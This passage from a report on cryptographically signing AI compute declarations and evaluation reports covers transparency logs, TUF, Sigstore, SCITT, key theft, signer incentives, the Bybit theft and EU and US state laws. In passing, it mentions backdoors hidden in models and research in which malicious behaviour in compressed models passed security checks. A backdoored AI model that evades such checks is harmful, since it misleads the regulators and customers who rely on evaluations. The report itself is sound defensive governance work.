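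Revocation was a weak remedy. A browser can check with the CA whether a certificate is still good, but ENISA noted that browsers often skipped this check or gave no clear warning when it failed. DigiNotar's server also treated a certificate as good unless it was on the revoked list, which could not include false certificates that DigiNotar had no record of. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began approving only certificates that it knew to be genuine.

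The Gmail user got a warning because Chrome, Google's browser, made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. Someone shown a false certificate for another company's site would have seen no warning.

### How a public log works

Google could have spotted the false certificate itself if it had been able to see every certificate that CAs signed in its name. Certificate Transparency makes this possible. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs that let anyone audit both the CAs and the logs themselves. This specification is experimental, and the logs that browsers use today derive from the first version, but both versions use the same kind of tree.

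1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to include the entry, typically within a day. The CA puts these promises in the certificate.
3. The log adds the entry to its tree and signs the new top hash, a single number that depends on every entry.
4. A browser rejects a certificate that lacks promises from enough recognised logs. Chrome and Safari have enforced this since 2018.
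5. Monitors download new entries and alert the owners of the names they watch.

The tree is a Merkle tree, in which each number above the bottom row is a hash of the two numbers below it. Take four certificates with the hashes 21, 64, 35 and 72. The toy hash here writes two numbers side by side and takes the remainder on division by 97. (The earlier divisor, 33, would give the same answer for two-digit numbers in either order.)

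- Certificates 1 and 2: 2164 leaves 30.
- Certificates 3 and 4: 3572 leaves 80.
- Top hash: 3080 leaves 73.

To let the owner of certificate 3 check that it was included, the log supplies an **inclusion proof** of two numbers, 72 and 30. The owner combines 35 with 72 to get 80, then 30 with 80 to get 73, which matches the signed top hash. The owner does not need to see the other certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one number to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries has about 20 numbers.

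A monitor also has to be able to check that a log hasn't changed its earlier entries. Suppose a monitor checked the log when it held only the first two certificates and the top hash was 30. The log now has four entries, and it supplies a **consistency proof** that it extends the old one, which here is the single number 80. The monitor combines its own 30 with 80 and gets 73, which matches the top hash of the four-entry log.

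If the log had secretly swapped certificate 2 for one with the hash 46, the left half would be 12 and the top hash 19. The monitor would still get 73 from 30 and 80, which doesn't match 19, so it would detect the swap. With numbers this small, the log could hide the swap by sending 26 instead of 80, because 3026 leaves a remainder of 19. With a real hash function, finding such a number is infeasible.

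A dishonest log operator could also keep two trees, each consistent with its own past, and show them to different people. One monitor might hold a signed top hash of 73 for four entries, while another holds a signed top hash of 19 for the same number of entries. Neither would see anything wrong until they compared hashes, but then the two signatures would prove that the operator had cheated. Monitors therefore need a way to exchange top hashes that the operator does not control.

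If browsers had required certificates to be logged in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate would have failed in every browser that enforced the rule unless it was logged. Logging it would have made it visible to Google by about 28 July, a month before the forum post, because attackers were already using it on 27 July. The rule would not have kept the intruder out of DigiNotar, and it would have helped a small website much less if nobody was watching the log on its behalf.

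### What a log entry proves

A log entry shows that a signed statement existed by a certain time. It doesn't show when the signer wrote the statement, which may have been long before, or that the statement is true. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a recent standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends logging to other kinds of signed statement. It states that issuers can make false statements, and that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it.

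Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues' remedy is for readers to refuse any statement without proof of registration. This catches an unregistered statement only if someone presents it. If an evaluator runs ten tests, registers the eight favorable results and never shows anyone the other two, the log will look normal. A regulator could catch this only with a separate list of the tests the evaluator had agreed to run.

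A log will also accept a false report that a thief has signed with the evaluator's key, because the signature is valid. The evaluator is best placed to notice the forgery because it knows which reports it has signed, so it should compare every log entry in its name with its own records. DigiNotar ran a similar check on 19 July, but the check had not been working until then, and it covered only what was in DigiNotar's own systems.

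### Four keys for keeping a list current

Readers also need to know that they have the latest list of valid reports or software. An attacker who cannot forge a signature may still be able to serve last year's list, which has genuine signatures. That list could include a program with a known flaw or a report that the evaluator has since withdrawn.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates safely, deals with this by giving different jobs to different keys. In a June 2026 table, Thomson Reuters (2026) lists who signs for each role in its TUF repository and when the signatures expire.

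| Role | What its key signs | Signer at Thomson Reuters | Days left on 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | One named person | 360 |
| Targets | The hashes of the files that users may install | The same person | 364 |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | An online key | 9 |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | An online key | 7 |

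The timestamp key has to sign every few days, so it is kept on a server that signs automatically. Someone who steals it can keep users on an old snapshot but can't add a file of their own, because that takes the targets key. The snapshot key prevents an attacker from combining a new list from one part of the repository with an old list from another. If someone steals the targets key, the holders of the root key can name a replacement.

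This would make it easier for an evaluator to keep publishing a current list of the reports it endorses. Staff would sign the list with an offline key whenever it changed, and a server would confirm every week that the list was still the latest. A regulator that received a list with an expired timestamp would know to ask for a newer one.

Separating the root and targets roles gives little protection if one person can sign for both. At Thomson Reuters, one person's signature is enough for either role, so anyone who obtains that person's key has full control of the repository. TUF allows a quorum for each role but does not require one.

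### Signing keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses TUF with a quorum. According to *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (Conner, 2026), its users include npm and PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python. Developers who publish packages there with Sigstore don't have to guard a signing key for years.

A developer who wants to sign a package logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. The developer's computer generates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the login and lasts for about ten minutes. The computer signs the package, records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor, and deletes the signing key. Years later, a user can still check the package by confirming that Rekor recorded the signature during those ten minutes.

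To do this, the user's software needs the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor. Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* explains that trust in both keys depends on Sigstore's TUF root, which Sigstore created at a live-streamed ceremony in June 2021. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) says the plan called for five community members from different companies and regions. Each would generate a key on a hardware token, publish the public half where viewers could check it immediately, and sign the first root file.

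Sigstore's operating instructions set a quorum of 3 of 5 for both root and targets, and a description of the published root in Sigstore's *root-signing* gives the same figure. The threshold may have changed since then, but anyone can look up the current one in the TUF root file, which also lists the permitted keys. With the invented rates used earlier (10% of holders absent and 5% corrupt), a 3-of-5 quorum would fail to assemble about 0.9% of the time, and there would be about a 0.1% chance of three corrupt holders.

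Sigstore's holders have five separate keys, and each user's software counts the signatures to enforce the quorum, whereas the DNS root signs with one key that smart cards unlock. An attacker therefore can't get around Sigstore's quorum by breaking into one HSM. Including several signatures makes the file larger, but that hardly matters for a file that changes a few times a year.

With no long-lived signing key to steal, attackers have more reason to target the developer's login. Someone who takes over a developer's account can get a genuine certificate and sign malware with it. The signature will appear in Rekor under the developer's name, but the developer will find it only if they check. Fulcio's own key also stays online, as DigiNotar's keys did. If someone misused it, Sigstore's keyholders would have to replace it through the root.

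An evaluator could run its own service of this kind. Petrov (2026) describes setting one up with private copies of Fulcio and Rekor, then adding TUF because it was inconvenient to copy the file of trusted keys to every machine by hand and recopy it after each change.

Software for signing AI evaluations this way already exists on a small scale. insideLLMs' *Verifiable Evaluation* documents an open-source tool that generates attestations for a finished test run, signs them with Sigstore and can attach proof that they are in a log. When users check a signature, they can specify which identity provider must have verified the signer's identity. The documentation's example specifies only GitHub's automation service, which many people can use, so a regulator would want to specify the evaluator's own account as well.

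### Receipts for any signed statement

Certificate Transparency handles only web certificates, and Rekor handles mostly software. The IETF has generalised the idea to statements about any subject in an architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), which Birkholz and colleagues set out.

| SCITT term | On the web | For an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Evaluator |
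| Signed statement | Certificate | Report, or a hash of it |
| Transparency service | Certificate log | Log that the regulator accepts |
| Receipt | The log's signed promise | The log's signed proof of inclusion |
| Relying party | Browser | Regulator or customer |

The issuer signs a statement that names the issuer and the subject. The SCITT transparency service checks the signature against its list of trust roots, applies any other registration rules, adds the statement to its tree and returns a receipt. The service must register the statement before releasing the receipt, so the receipt is stronger evidence than a web log's promise to add a certificate later. The issuer can attach the receipt to the report, and a regulator can then check both offline.

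The service must also register its own rules and trust roots in the same log. If it quietly began accepting reports from an unaccredited company, an auditor could find the change and its position in the log.

The IETF published the SCITT architecture only in June 2026, as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, together with the receipt format defined in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). In late July, the IETF working group's status page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed a standard interface for talking to these services as approved and awaiting publication, and another receipt format as still under review. The architecture covers software supply chains for now, though Birkholz and colleagues say it applies to other kinds of statement. Someone would still have to specify what an evaluation report must contain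 and how to name the model it describes.

### Two versions of one report

Suppose an evaluator signs a report for the regulator with the finding that a model helped with 12% of dangerous requests. The evaluator then signs a second version for the developer's customers, with the figure changed to 2%. Both signatures are valid, and neither the regulator nor the customers have reason to suspect that the other version exists.

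If the regulator and the customers require receipts from the same log, the evaluator has to register both reports there, and anyone who searches for the model finds two entries. The 2% figure may be an honest correction, which SCITT allows an issuer to register under the same subject. In that case, the log shows which version came later, and the regulator or customers can ask the evaluator to explain.

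The evaluator could try to avoid this by giving the model a different name in each report, because SCITT lets the issuer choose how to identify the subject. Readers should insist on an identifier that the evaluator can't vary, such as the hash of the model file. The evaluator might also use two different logs, so readers have to agree on which log to check.

The evaluator's last resort would be to collude with the log's operator, who could show the regulator a log containing one version and the customers a log containing the other. If the two versions have the toy hashes 64 and 46 and each is the second entry in its four-entry tree, the regulator receives a top hash of 73 and the customers receive 19. They could expose both the evaluator and the log by comparing top hashes over the phone. Readers who can't compare hashes with each other, perhaps because they are in rival states, could require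 receipts from two logs under separate control.

### When the evaluator's key is stolen

Barker and Barker's remedy for a stolen key, described earlier, is a timestamp from a separate service. The evaluator sends the service a hash of the signed report, and the service adds the time and signs the result with its own key. A log's receipt can also serve as the timestamp if readers trust the log's clock.

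Suppose a thief copies the evaluator's key on 20 May and the evaluator finds out on 10 June. The evaluator revokes the key and announces that nobody should accept signatures made with it on or after 20 May.

| Document | Signature | Timestamp | Should a regulator accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report of 3 March | Valid | 3 March | Yes |
| Forgery made on 25 May and dated 3 March | Valid | 25 May, or none | No |
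| Genuine report of 1 June | Valid | 1 June | Not until the evaluator signs it again with a new key |

If DigiNotar's certificates had had trustworthy timestamps, browser makers could have kept accepting those issued before the intruder reached the CA servers on 1 July. In 2024, Chrome used log timestamps this way when it stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large CA with a poor compliance record. Certificates logged before a cut-off date kept working until they expired.

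A timestamp protects the evaluator's reports only if it covers the signature. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) defines two ways to add a timestamp to the signature format that SCITT uses. In the first, the signer signs the document and the service then timestamps the signature. In the second, the service timestamps the document and the signer then signs both the document and the timestamp, which is useful for showing that the document is old. With the second method, a thief could take a draft that the evaluator timestamped in March and decided not to issue, and sign it in May.

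A thief with the timestamp service's key could also backdate anything, so an important report should have timestamps from two independent services. If a log's key is stolen, the SCITT architecture suggests going back to the log's last state before the theft and issuing new receipts from there. Honest reports registered after that point would have to be registered again. The architecture leaves how to revoke stolen keys to other documents, so regulators and evaluators would have to agree in advance on who announces the date of a theft and where.

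### Logging a hash instead of the report

Developers have good reason to object to a public log, because an evaluation report may describe an unreleased model, security weaknesses or test questions that the evaluator wants to reuse. Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to sign and register only the hash of a document that is too large or too sensitive to hand over. The evaluator gives the report itself to the regulator, who hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the log.

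A logged hash can reveal a file's contents if they are easy to guess. Suppose a compute declaration follows a standard form, and a competitor knows everything in it except a total between 1.0 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25, given to two significant figures. There are 90 possible totals, so the competitor can hash all 90 versions in an instant and see which hash is in the log. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and giving that number only to readers who may see the declaration.

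The entry itself also shows which evaluator registered a report about which model, and on what day, so competitors could infer that a launch is near. The evaluator could replace the model's name with a code that only approved readers can link to it, but then outsiders couldn't search for conflicting reports on the model, and the regulator would have to do it alone. A log open only to regulators and accredited auditors has the same drawback.

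A hash also prevents the log's operator from checking the report, so the operator can't reject one that leaves out a required test. Outsiders who find two hashes for the same model can't tell whether the change corrected a spelling mistake or reversed a finding. The hash function also has to remain secure for as long as anyone relies on the entry, and the industry has already had to retire one widely used function, SHA-1.

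Finally, nobody can recover a report from its hash. If the evaluator loses the file or refuses to produce it, the log shows only that a report once existed. A regulator that accepts hash-only entries should therefore get a copy of the full report, encrypted if necessary, on the day the evaluator registers it.

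## Who should be able to sign a compute declaration or an evaluation report?

A transparency log can show that an evaluator signed two versions of a report, but not whether the evaluator could know if what it signed was true. Five kinds of organisation might sign a compute declaration or an evaluation report: the developer, its cloud provider, an outside evaluator that tests the model, an auditor that checks whether the developer followed its procedures, and a regulator.

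| Signer | What it can observe | What it could gain from a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including runs it never mentions | Staying under a threshold, or an earlier release |
| Cloud provider | Which chips a customer rented, and for how long | Keeping a large customer, or protecting an investment in it |
| Outside evaluator | The model's behaviour, as far as the developer allows access | Further contracts and access to the next model |
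| Auditor | Documents, staff and internal controls | Next year's fee |
| Regulator | What others submit, and what it can demand by law | Fewer embarrassing failures, or an advantage for a domestic company |

The motives in the last column are plausible but not drawn from documented cases. Tlaie and Farrell argue for outside reviewers because organisational biases and commercial priorities often constrain a developer's own assessments. An outside evaluator also has a commercial priority if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

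A sensible rule is that each organisation signs only what it has observed. In the running example, a cloud provider that rents out 16,000 accelerators for 60 days knows both numbers from its billing records, and the chip maker publishes the chip's peak speed. Only the developer has a good measurement of the 40% utilisation. The provider can therefore sign a statement that the developer used 23.04 million chip-hours without vouching for the total of 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

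That narrower statement is still useful. At full utilisation, those chip-hours would yield about 8.3 × 10^25 operations, so a training run that used them all would stay under the EU threshold of 10^25 only if the chips averaged less than about 12% of their peak speed. Few companies would pay for 16,000 accelerators and leave seven eighths of their capacity unused. If the developer declared only 4,000 chips, the provider's figure would be four times as high.

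The provider can't easily tell training from 60 days of serving customers, though, and it knows nothing about chips rented elsewhere. Some developers have no independent provider. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in it.

### Co-signatures and countersignatures

If only the developer signs, a regulator learns what the developer claims and can hold the developer to it. A second organisation can co-sign by signing the same file independently, or countersign by signing both the file and the developer's signature.

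In the toy example, the declaration's hash was 3 and the developer's signature was 9. Suppose the cloud provider has its own RSA key, with modulus 55, public exponent 3 and secret exponent 27.

- Co-signature: the provider signs the hash. 3^27 leaves a remainder of 42 on division by 55, and to check it, 42^3 leaves 3.
- Countersignature: the provider writes the hash and the developer's signature side by side, which gives 39, and signs that. 39^27 leaves 19, and 19^3 leaves 39.

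If someone removes the developer's signature, the provider's co-signature still matches the file, so the provider looks like the sole author of the total. Nobody can check a countersignature without the developer's signature.

Neither method shows what the second organisation checked, so its signature has to cover a sentence that does.

| Arrangement for the 3.3 × 10^25 run | What a regulator learns | Main weakness |
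|---|---|---|
| Developer signs the total | The developer claims this figure | The developer may have chosen it freely |
| Developer and provider co-sign the total | Both claim this figure | The provider may have copied the utilisation from the developer |
| Provider signs the chip-hours, developer signs the total | Two figures that have to be consistent | The developer may have used other chips |
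| Auditor countersigns "recalculated from job records" | An outsider has repeated the sum | The records come from the developer |
| Regulator countersigns "received on 3 March" | When the declaration arrived | Readers may mistake a receipt for approval |

The third arrangement seems best for compute when the provider is independent, and adding a regulator's receipt to it takes little extra work. For an evaluation, the developer should sign the hash of the model it handed over, and the evaluator should sign the result. If the developer also signed the result, readers might suspect that the developer had a veto over it.

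The developer may not know which tests took place. When the European Commission evaluates a model under the AI Act, it can require the provider to disable any logging that would record the Commission's access. The provider could then confirm which model it supplied, but little else.

### What current law requires

The European Commission's *Article 52*, a page of its help service for the AI Act, sets out a provider's duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The run in the example passes 10^25 operations on day 19 of 60, so the notification is due by about day 33 at the latest, and earlier if the developer knew from its plans that the run would cross the threshold. The figure in that notification is partly a forecast, so the final total needs a second signed statement.

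Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of such models to evaluate them, with documented adversarial testing, but does not require an outsider to do it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert and a provider share ownership, management or staff, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must file a declaration of interest, and the provider may object to the choice.

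The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires outside audits for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, notes that the audit requirement goes further than the corresponding laws in California and New York. The example run falls short of the compute threshold, which the same cluster would need about 181 days to reach. However, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer could cross the threshold months after the original run.

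The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the annual audits begin a year later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and does not have to test a model. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act fines developers for breaking these rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but does not fine an auditor who signs a careless report. A first fine would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to commission an audit.

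CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on how third-party organisations can assess AI systems and another, AB 1405, that creates a registry of AI auditors. The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, according to the text of *AB 1405* (2026) in CalMatters' legislative database. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that state law requires for AI systems.

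An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired afterward therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

| Rule | Who must act | What they produce | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | Notification within two weeks | None specified |
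| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer | Evaluation of its own model | None specified |
| EU rules on Commission evaluations and fines | Commission and developer | Documents in the case | Qualified electronic signature if sent digitally |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer and outside auditor | Annual audit report from 2028 | Lead auditor's signature |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | Audit report from 2029 | Signed and dated statement |

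Only the third of these rules requires a cryptographic signature. In Illinois and California, a signature in ink would probably do.

The California registry could still become a trust root. The state will publish each auditor's name, contact details and registration number. If it also published the auditor's public key, which the law does not require, anyone with an audit report could check the signature against the registry. The state would also need a way to suspend a stolen key the same day. To remove an auditor, it must first give written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. That is fair to the auditor, but a thief could keep signing reports in the meantime.

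### Qualified seals

EU law already provides a cryptographic signature for legal entities, such as companies and public agencies. It is called a qualified electronic seal, and its counterpart for individuals is the qualified electronic signature. Both come from the eIDAS regulation, which the EU adopted in 2014 and revised in 2024.

An evaluator that wants a seal doesn't have to keep the key itself. It can hire a qualified trust service provider, a company that a national authority has vetted and placed on a public list:

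1. The trust service provider verifies the evaluator's legal identity, generates a key in a certified device and issues a certificate in the evaluator's name.
2. The evaluator hashes the finished report on its own computer and sends the provider only the hash.
3. An authorised employee of the evaluator logs in and approves that hash.
4. Software in the protected device checks the approval, applies the key to the hash and returns the seal.

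The European standard for remote signing has two control levels. The stricter one ties each approval to one hash, so the provider's staff can't reuse the approval for another document. The provider may copy the key only as a backup and must make no more copies than it needs to keep the service running.

The regulation requires a person who signs to have "sole control" over the use of the key. An organisation that uses a seal needs only control, so several employees or an automated system can use the key. The evaluator therefore has to decide for itself who may approve a report, and the seal won't show who approved it.

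A court in any EU country must presume that a document with a valid qualified electronic seal is unaltered and comes from the organisation named in the certificate. If an evaluator sealed a report saying that a model helped with 2% of dangerous requests and later disowned it, the evaluator would have to produce evidence that the report was altered or came from someone else. A court can't dismiss an ordinary electronic seal merely for being electronic, but whoever relies on it may have to prove where the document came from. The presumption for qualified seals doesn't cover whether the 2% figure is correct, and courts outside the EU need not apply it.

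The Commission's rules call for a qualified signature, so a seal alone would probably not satisfy them. An evaluator could use both, so that the seal identifies the organisation and the signature identifies a person who takes responsibility.

### Writing, approving and operating the key

Remote sealing separates operating a key from deciding to use it, and an evaluator should also separate that decision from writing the report. The testing team writes the report because it knows what happened in the tests, and other people approve it after comparing it with the test logs. A custodian, either in-house or at a trust service provider, operates the key and rejects any file without the required approvals. The custodian doesn't need to judge the findings, and the approvers can't use the key without the custodian.

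This arrangement can still fail if everyone relies on the same screen. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about 400,000 ether, then worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. The approvers checked each transaction on a web page from a company called Safe. Attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The altered page showed the approvers, including Bybit's chief executive, a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but it sent their signing devices a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed only technical data that was hard to interpret. The approvers signed, and the attackers emptied the wallet without stealing any keys.

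A larger quorum would not have helped, because every additional approver would have seen the same false page. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling the page that all seven approvers use, the risk of a false signature is at least 1%, whether the quorum is 5 of 7 or 7 of 7.

An evaluator faces the same danger when its staff approve reports through a web portal, including one run by a trust service provider. The portal could display the true finding of 12% and submit a file that says 2%. To prevent this, approvers need separate ways to see what they are signing:

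- Each approver gets the file directly from the testing team and hashes it on their own computer. At least two of them use software from different suppliers.
- The device that holds an approver's key shows the hash, the model and the main result on its own screen before it accepts the approval.
- The approvers compare the hashes by phone or in person.
- One approver recalculates the main result from the raw test logs.

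The first three steps ensure that everyone approves the same file, and the last step can catch a mistake that was in the file from the start. The file should be in a simple text format, because a PDF can look different in different programs.

### Approval under a deadline

Comparing hashes takes minutes, but recalculating a result may take a day, and some deadlines are short. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a company has five approvers, and each independently has an 80% chance of being reachable and finishing the checks within 24 hours. The company would miss the 24-hour deadline 5.8% of the time if three must approve, 0.7% if two must, and 0.03% if only one must.

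It makes sense to let one duty officer sign a short first notice of an incident, with a key whose certificate permits nothing else. The full quorum can approve a corrected version later, since Illinois allows developers to amend their reports. Someone who stole the duty officer's key could send a false incident notice but couldn't sign a clean evaluation report for a dangerous model.

An evaluation report can usually wait a few days for the full quorum, but a launch date can add pressure to sign sooner. Illinois requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. A developer launching on Friday will want the evaluator's signature by Thursday. The evaluator and developer should therefore agree on how much time to allow for approval before testing begins.

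### What the signed report should contain

An evaluator's signature covers only what is in the file, so anything the evaluator leaves out is open to dispute. The table uses an invented report in which the model helped with 12% of dangerous requests.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters | The developer may sell a different version |
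| Test version | Hashes of the questions and scoring program | Someone may have used easier questions |
| Access | Queries only | Readers may assume a deeper inspection |
| Conditions | Filters on, one attempt per request, no tools | The model may do more harm in other settings |
| Result | Helped with 60 of 500 requests | Readers can't judge the uncertainty |
| Date | Tested 2–9 March, signed 16 March 2026 | Later changes to the model go unnoticed |
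| Expiry | 16 September 2026, or any change to the weights | People may rely on an outdated result |
| Conflicts of interest | Fixed fee from the developer, no shares | Readers can't judge independence |
| Accreditation | Registration number and certificate chain | Anyone could call themselves an evaluator |

An attested audit like the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues could supply the first two fields from the hardware, but people have to fill in the rest.

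Tlaie and Farrell rank evaluators' access to a model on a four-level scale. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons. De facto white-box access lets the evaluator run any analysis without copying the weights, and white-box access is unrestricted. One method for finding hidden backdoors needs at least grey-box access, so "no backdoor found" means much less in a report based on queries alone. The Commission could get white-box access for its own evaluations, because it can demand every level of access that the provider's employees have.

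Test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change the result a great deal. If the model helped with any dangerous request 12% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who tried ten times would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of requests also affects how precisely the rate can be estimated. With 60 successes in 500 requests, the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%.

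The new state laws cover only part of this list. Illinois requires the audit report to describe the methodology and conflicts of interest, and California requires the scope and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. Neither requires a hash of the model or an expiry date. California requires auditors to show their registration number in advertisements but doesn't list it among a report's required contents.

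### Secrets and scope

A developer has legitimate reasons to keep parts of a report private. Illinois lets developers redact an audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

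Redacting a report changes its hash, so the auditor's cryptographic signature would no longer match the redacted copy. The auditor could sign that copy too, after checking that the developer removed only what the law allows. Alternatively, the auditor could add a random number to each part of the report, hash each part separately, combine the hashes in a tree like the one in certificate logs, and sign the top hash. The developer could then replace a secret part with its hash, and anyone could still verify the rest.

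The second method saves the auditor from signing again, but it lets the developer choose what to hide. If the developer hides the sentence "the evaluator could only send queries", the remaining text still has a valid signature but gives a false impression. The auditor should therefore bind the fields that define the scope (model and test versions, access, conditions, dates and conflicts of interest) into one part that nobody can remove. The developer can still hide test questions and details of security weaknesses.

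Some readers need the unredacted document. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the European Commission normally lets a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read its unredacted file under strict terms of disclosure. A foreign regulator or a group of customers could rely on a similar panel to confirm that the redactions don't change the document's meaning.

Confidentiality can also limit what the auditor sees before signing. Illinois lets developers require auditors to review material on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can read a file only on the developer's screen is in the same position as Bybit's approvers. The auditor should at least insist on computing the file's hash with their own software and taking the hash away. The hash reveals almost nothing about the file, and it lets the auditor check later that the developer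 kept the same file.

### A proposal to sign every stage of a model's life

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for records that a provider signs about a model, from its training data to its answers. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and its only listed author is Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI. The first page is marked "Standards Track", a status Sharif hopes it will reach but which the IETF has not decided to give it. The draft expired on 2 October 2026, and its own notice says it should be cited only as work in progress.

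The design has five linked records, each with the hash of the one before it:

1. A hash tree of the training documents.
2. A signature on the model's weights.
3. If the provider compresses the model, a record of how far each layer's weights moved.
4. A record that ties a signing key to one running copy of the model.
5. A signature on each answer.

The third record would help with the compressed model in Schnabl and colleagues' audit, because it would document how that model differs from the full model, layer by layer. But the draft cites research in which attackers hid malicious behaviour in compressed models that passed standard security checks, with an 88.7% success rate.

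Sharif defines no record for a compute declaration or an outside evaluator's findings. A reader could estimate the compute from the parameter and training token counts in the records, but the provider supplies both numbers. The sample records list 1.8 trillion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, for which the European Commission's formula for dense models gives 6 × 1.8 × 10^12 × 1.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold.

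All the keys in the design belong to the provider. A root key in an HSM certifies keys for each family of models, which in turn certify keys that last for days or weeks. Sharif warns that an attacker with the root key could forge the whole chain. The provider could do the same, since it holds that key. The sample record for training data includes claims that all the data is licensed and that screening flagged no poisoned documents, and a hash can't prove either claim. Only the deployment record has a place for evidence from a source other than the provider, which is a report signed by the chip.

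The rules for old keys also work better for a customer checking a new answer than for a regulator investigating one from last year. The draft recommends that the provider remove a replaced key from its public list after 30 days and keep it in its own archive. The regulator would then have to get the key from the company it is investigating. If someone steals a key, customers must reject everything signed with it, including genuine answers from before the theft.

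Parts of the design could still be useful to an evaluator, especially the linked hashes and the record of compression. Someone would have to add a place for other organisations' signatures and fields that define an evaluation's scope. They would also have to add a way to change algorithms, since the draft allows only one signature algorithm and leaves its replacement to a future version.

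## Who chooses the signature algorithm, and how is it changed?

A format that cannot change its signature algorithm, such as Sharif's, is risky for documents that people may need to check decades later, because few signature algorithms stay safe that long. Cryptographers use the term "algorithm agility" for the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system. This ability depends on several organisations, none of which can make the change alone.

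### Four decisions

Someone first has to standardise the algorithm by publishing a description exact enough for independently written programs to check each other's signatures. A body with authority over the system has to permit its use, and developers and hardware makers have to implement it. Finally, whoever holds a signing key has to generate a key for the new algorithm and sign with it.

| Decision | US federal systems | Web certificates | DNS root |
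|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise | NIST | NIST and the IETF | NIST and the IETF |
| Permit | NIST | CA/Browser Forum and browser makers | ICANN, guided by the IETF's list of required algorithms |
| Implement | Product makers | Developers of browser and CA software | Developers of resolvers, makers of HSMs |
| Switch | Each agency | Each CA and website | PTI and Verisign |

These decisions can be many years apart. ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, uses points on a curve instead of RSA's large primes and needs much shorter keys for the same strength. NIST added it to its signature standard in 2000. The IETF specified it for DNSSEC in 2012 and in 2019 required DNSSEC software to support the version that uses the P-256 curve. According to ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, ECDSA had overtaken RSA among signed domains by April 2024. The DNS root still uses RSA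 and won't carry an ECDSA signature until about 2028.

Retiring an algorithm is also slow. Under IETF's *DNSSEC Cryptographic Algorithm Recommendation Update Process*, an algorithm is expected to go from "must" to "may" or "not recommended" before it reaches "must not", unless there are strong security reasons to hurry. This gives developers time to add the successor. If the key holder switches before they do, a resolver may find only signatures it can't check. Under DNSSEC, the resolver then treats the zone as unsigned, so its users lose protection without noticing. If the resolver's only trust root uses the old algorithm, lookups fail.

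### The DNS root's plan to leave RSA

ICANN's *Root Zone Algorithm Rollover Study (Draft)* (2023) gives three possible reasons to change the root's algorithm: the current one turns out to be weak, another has better properties, or the operators want to practise before an emergency. RSA is not known to be weak, so the last two apply here. The study's criteria for a successor include:

- strength at least equal to the root's current 2,048-bit RSA;
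- a "must" on the IETF's list for software that checks signatures;
- proven use by resolvers and by a significant number of top-level domains;
- support from several HSM makers and software libraries;
- keys and signatures that keep DNS answers small.

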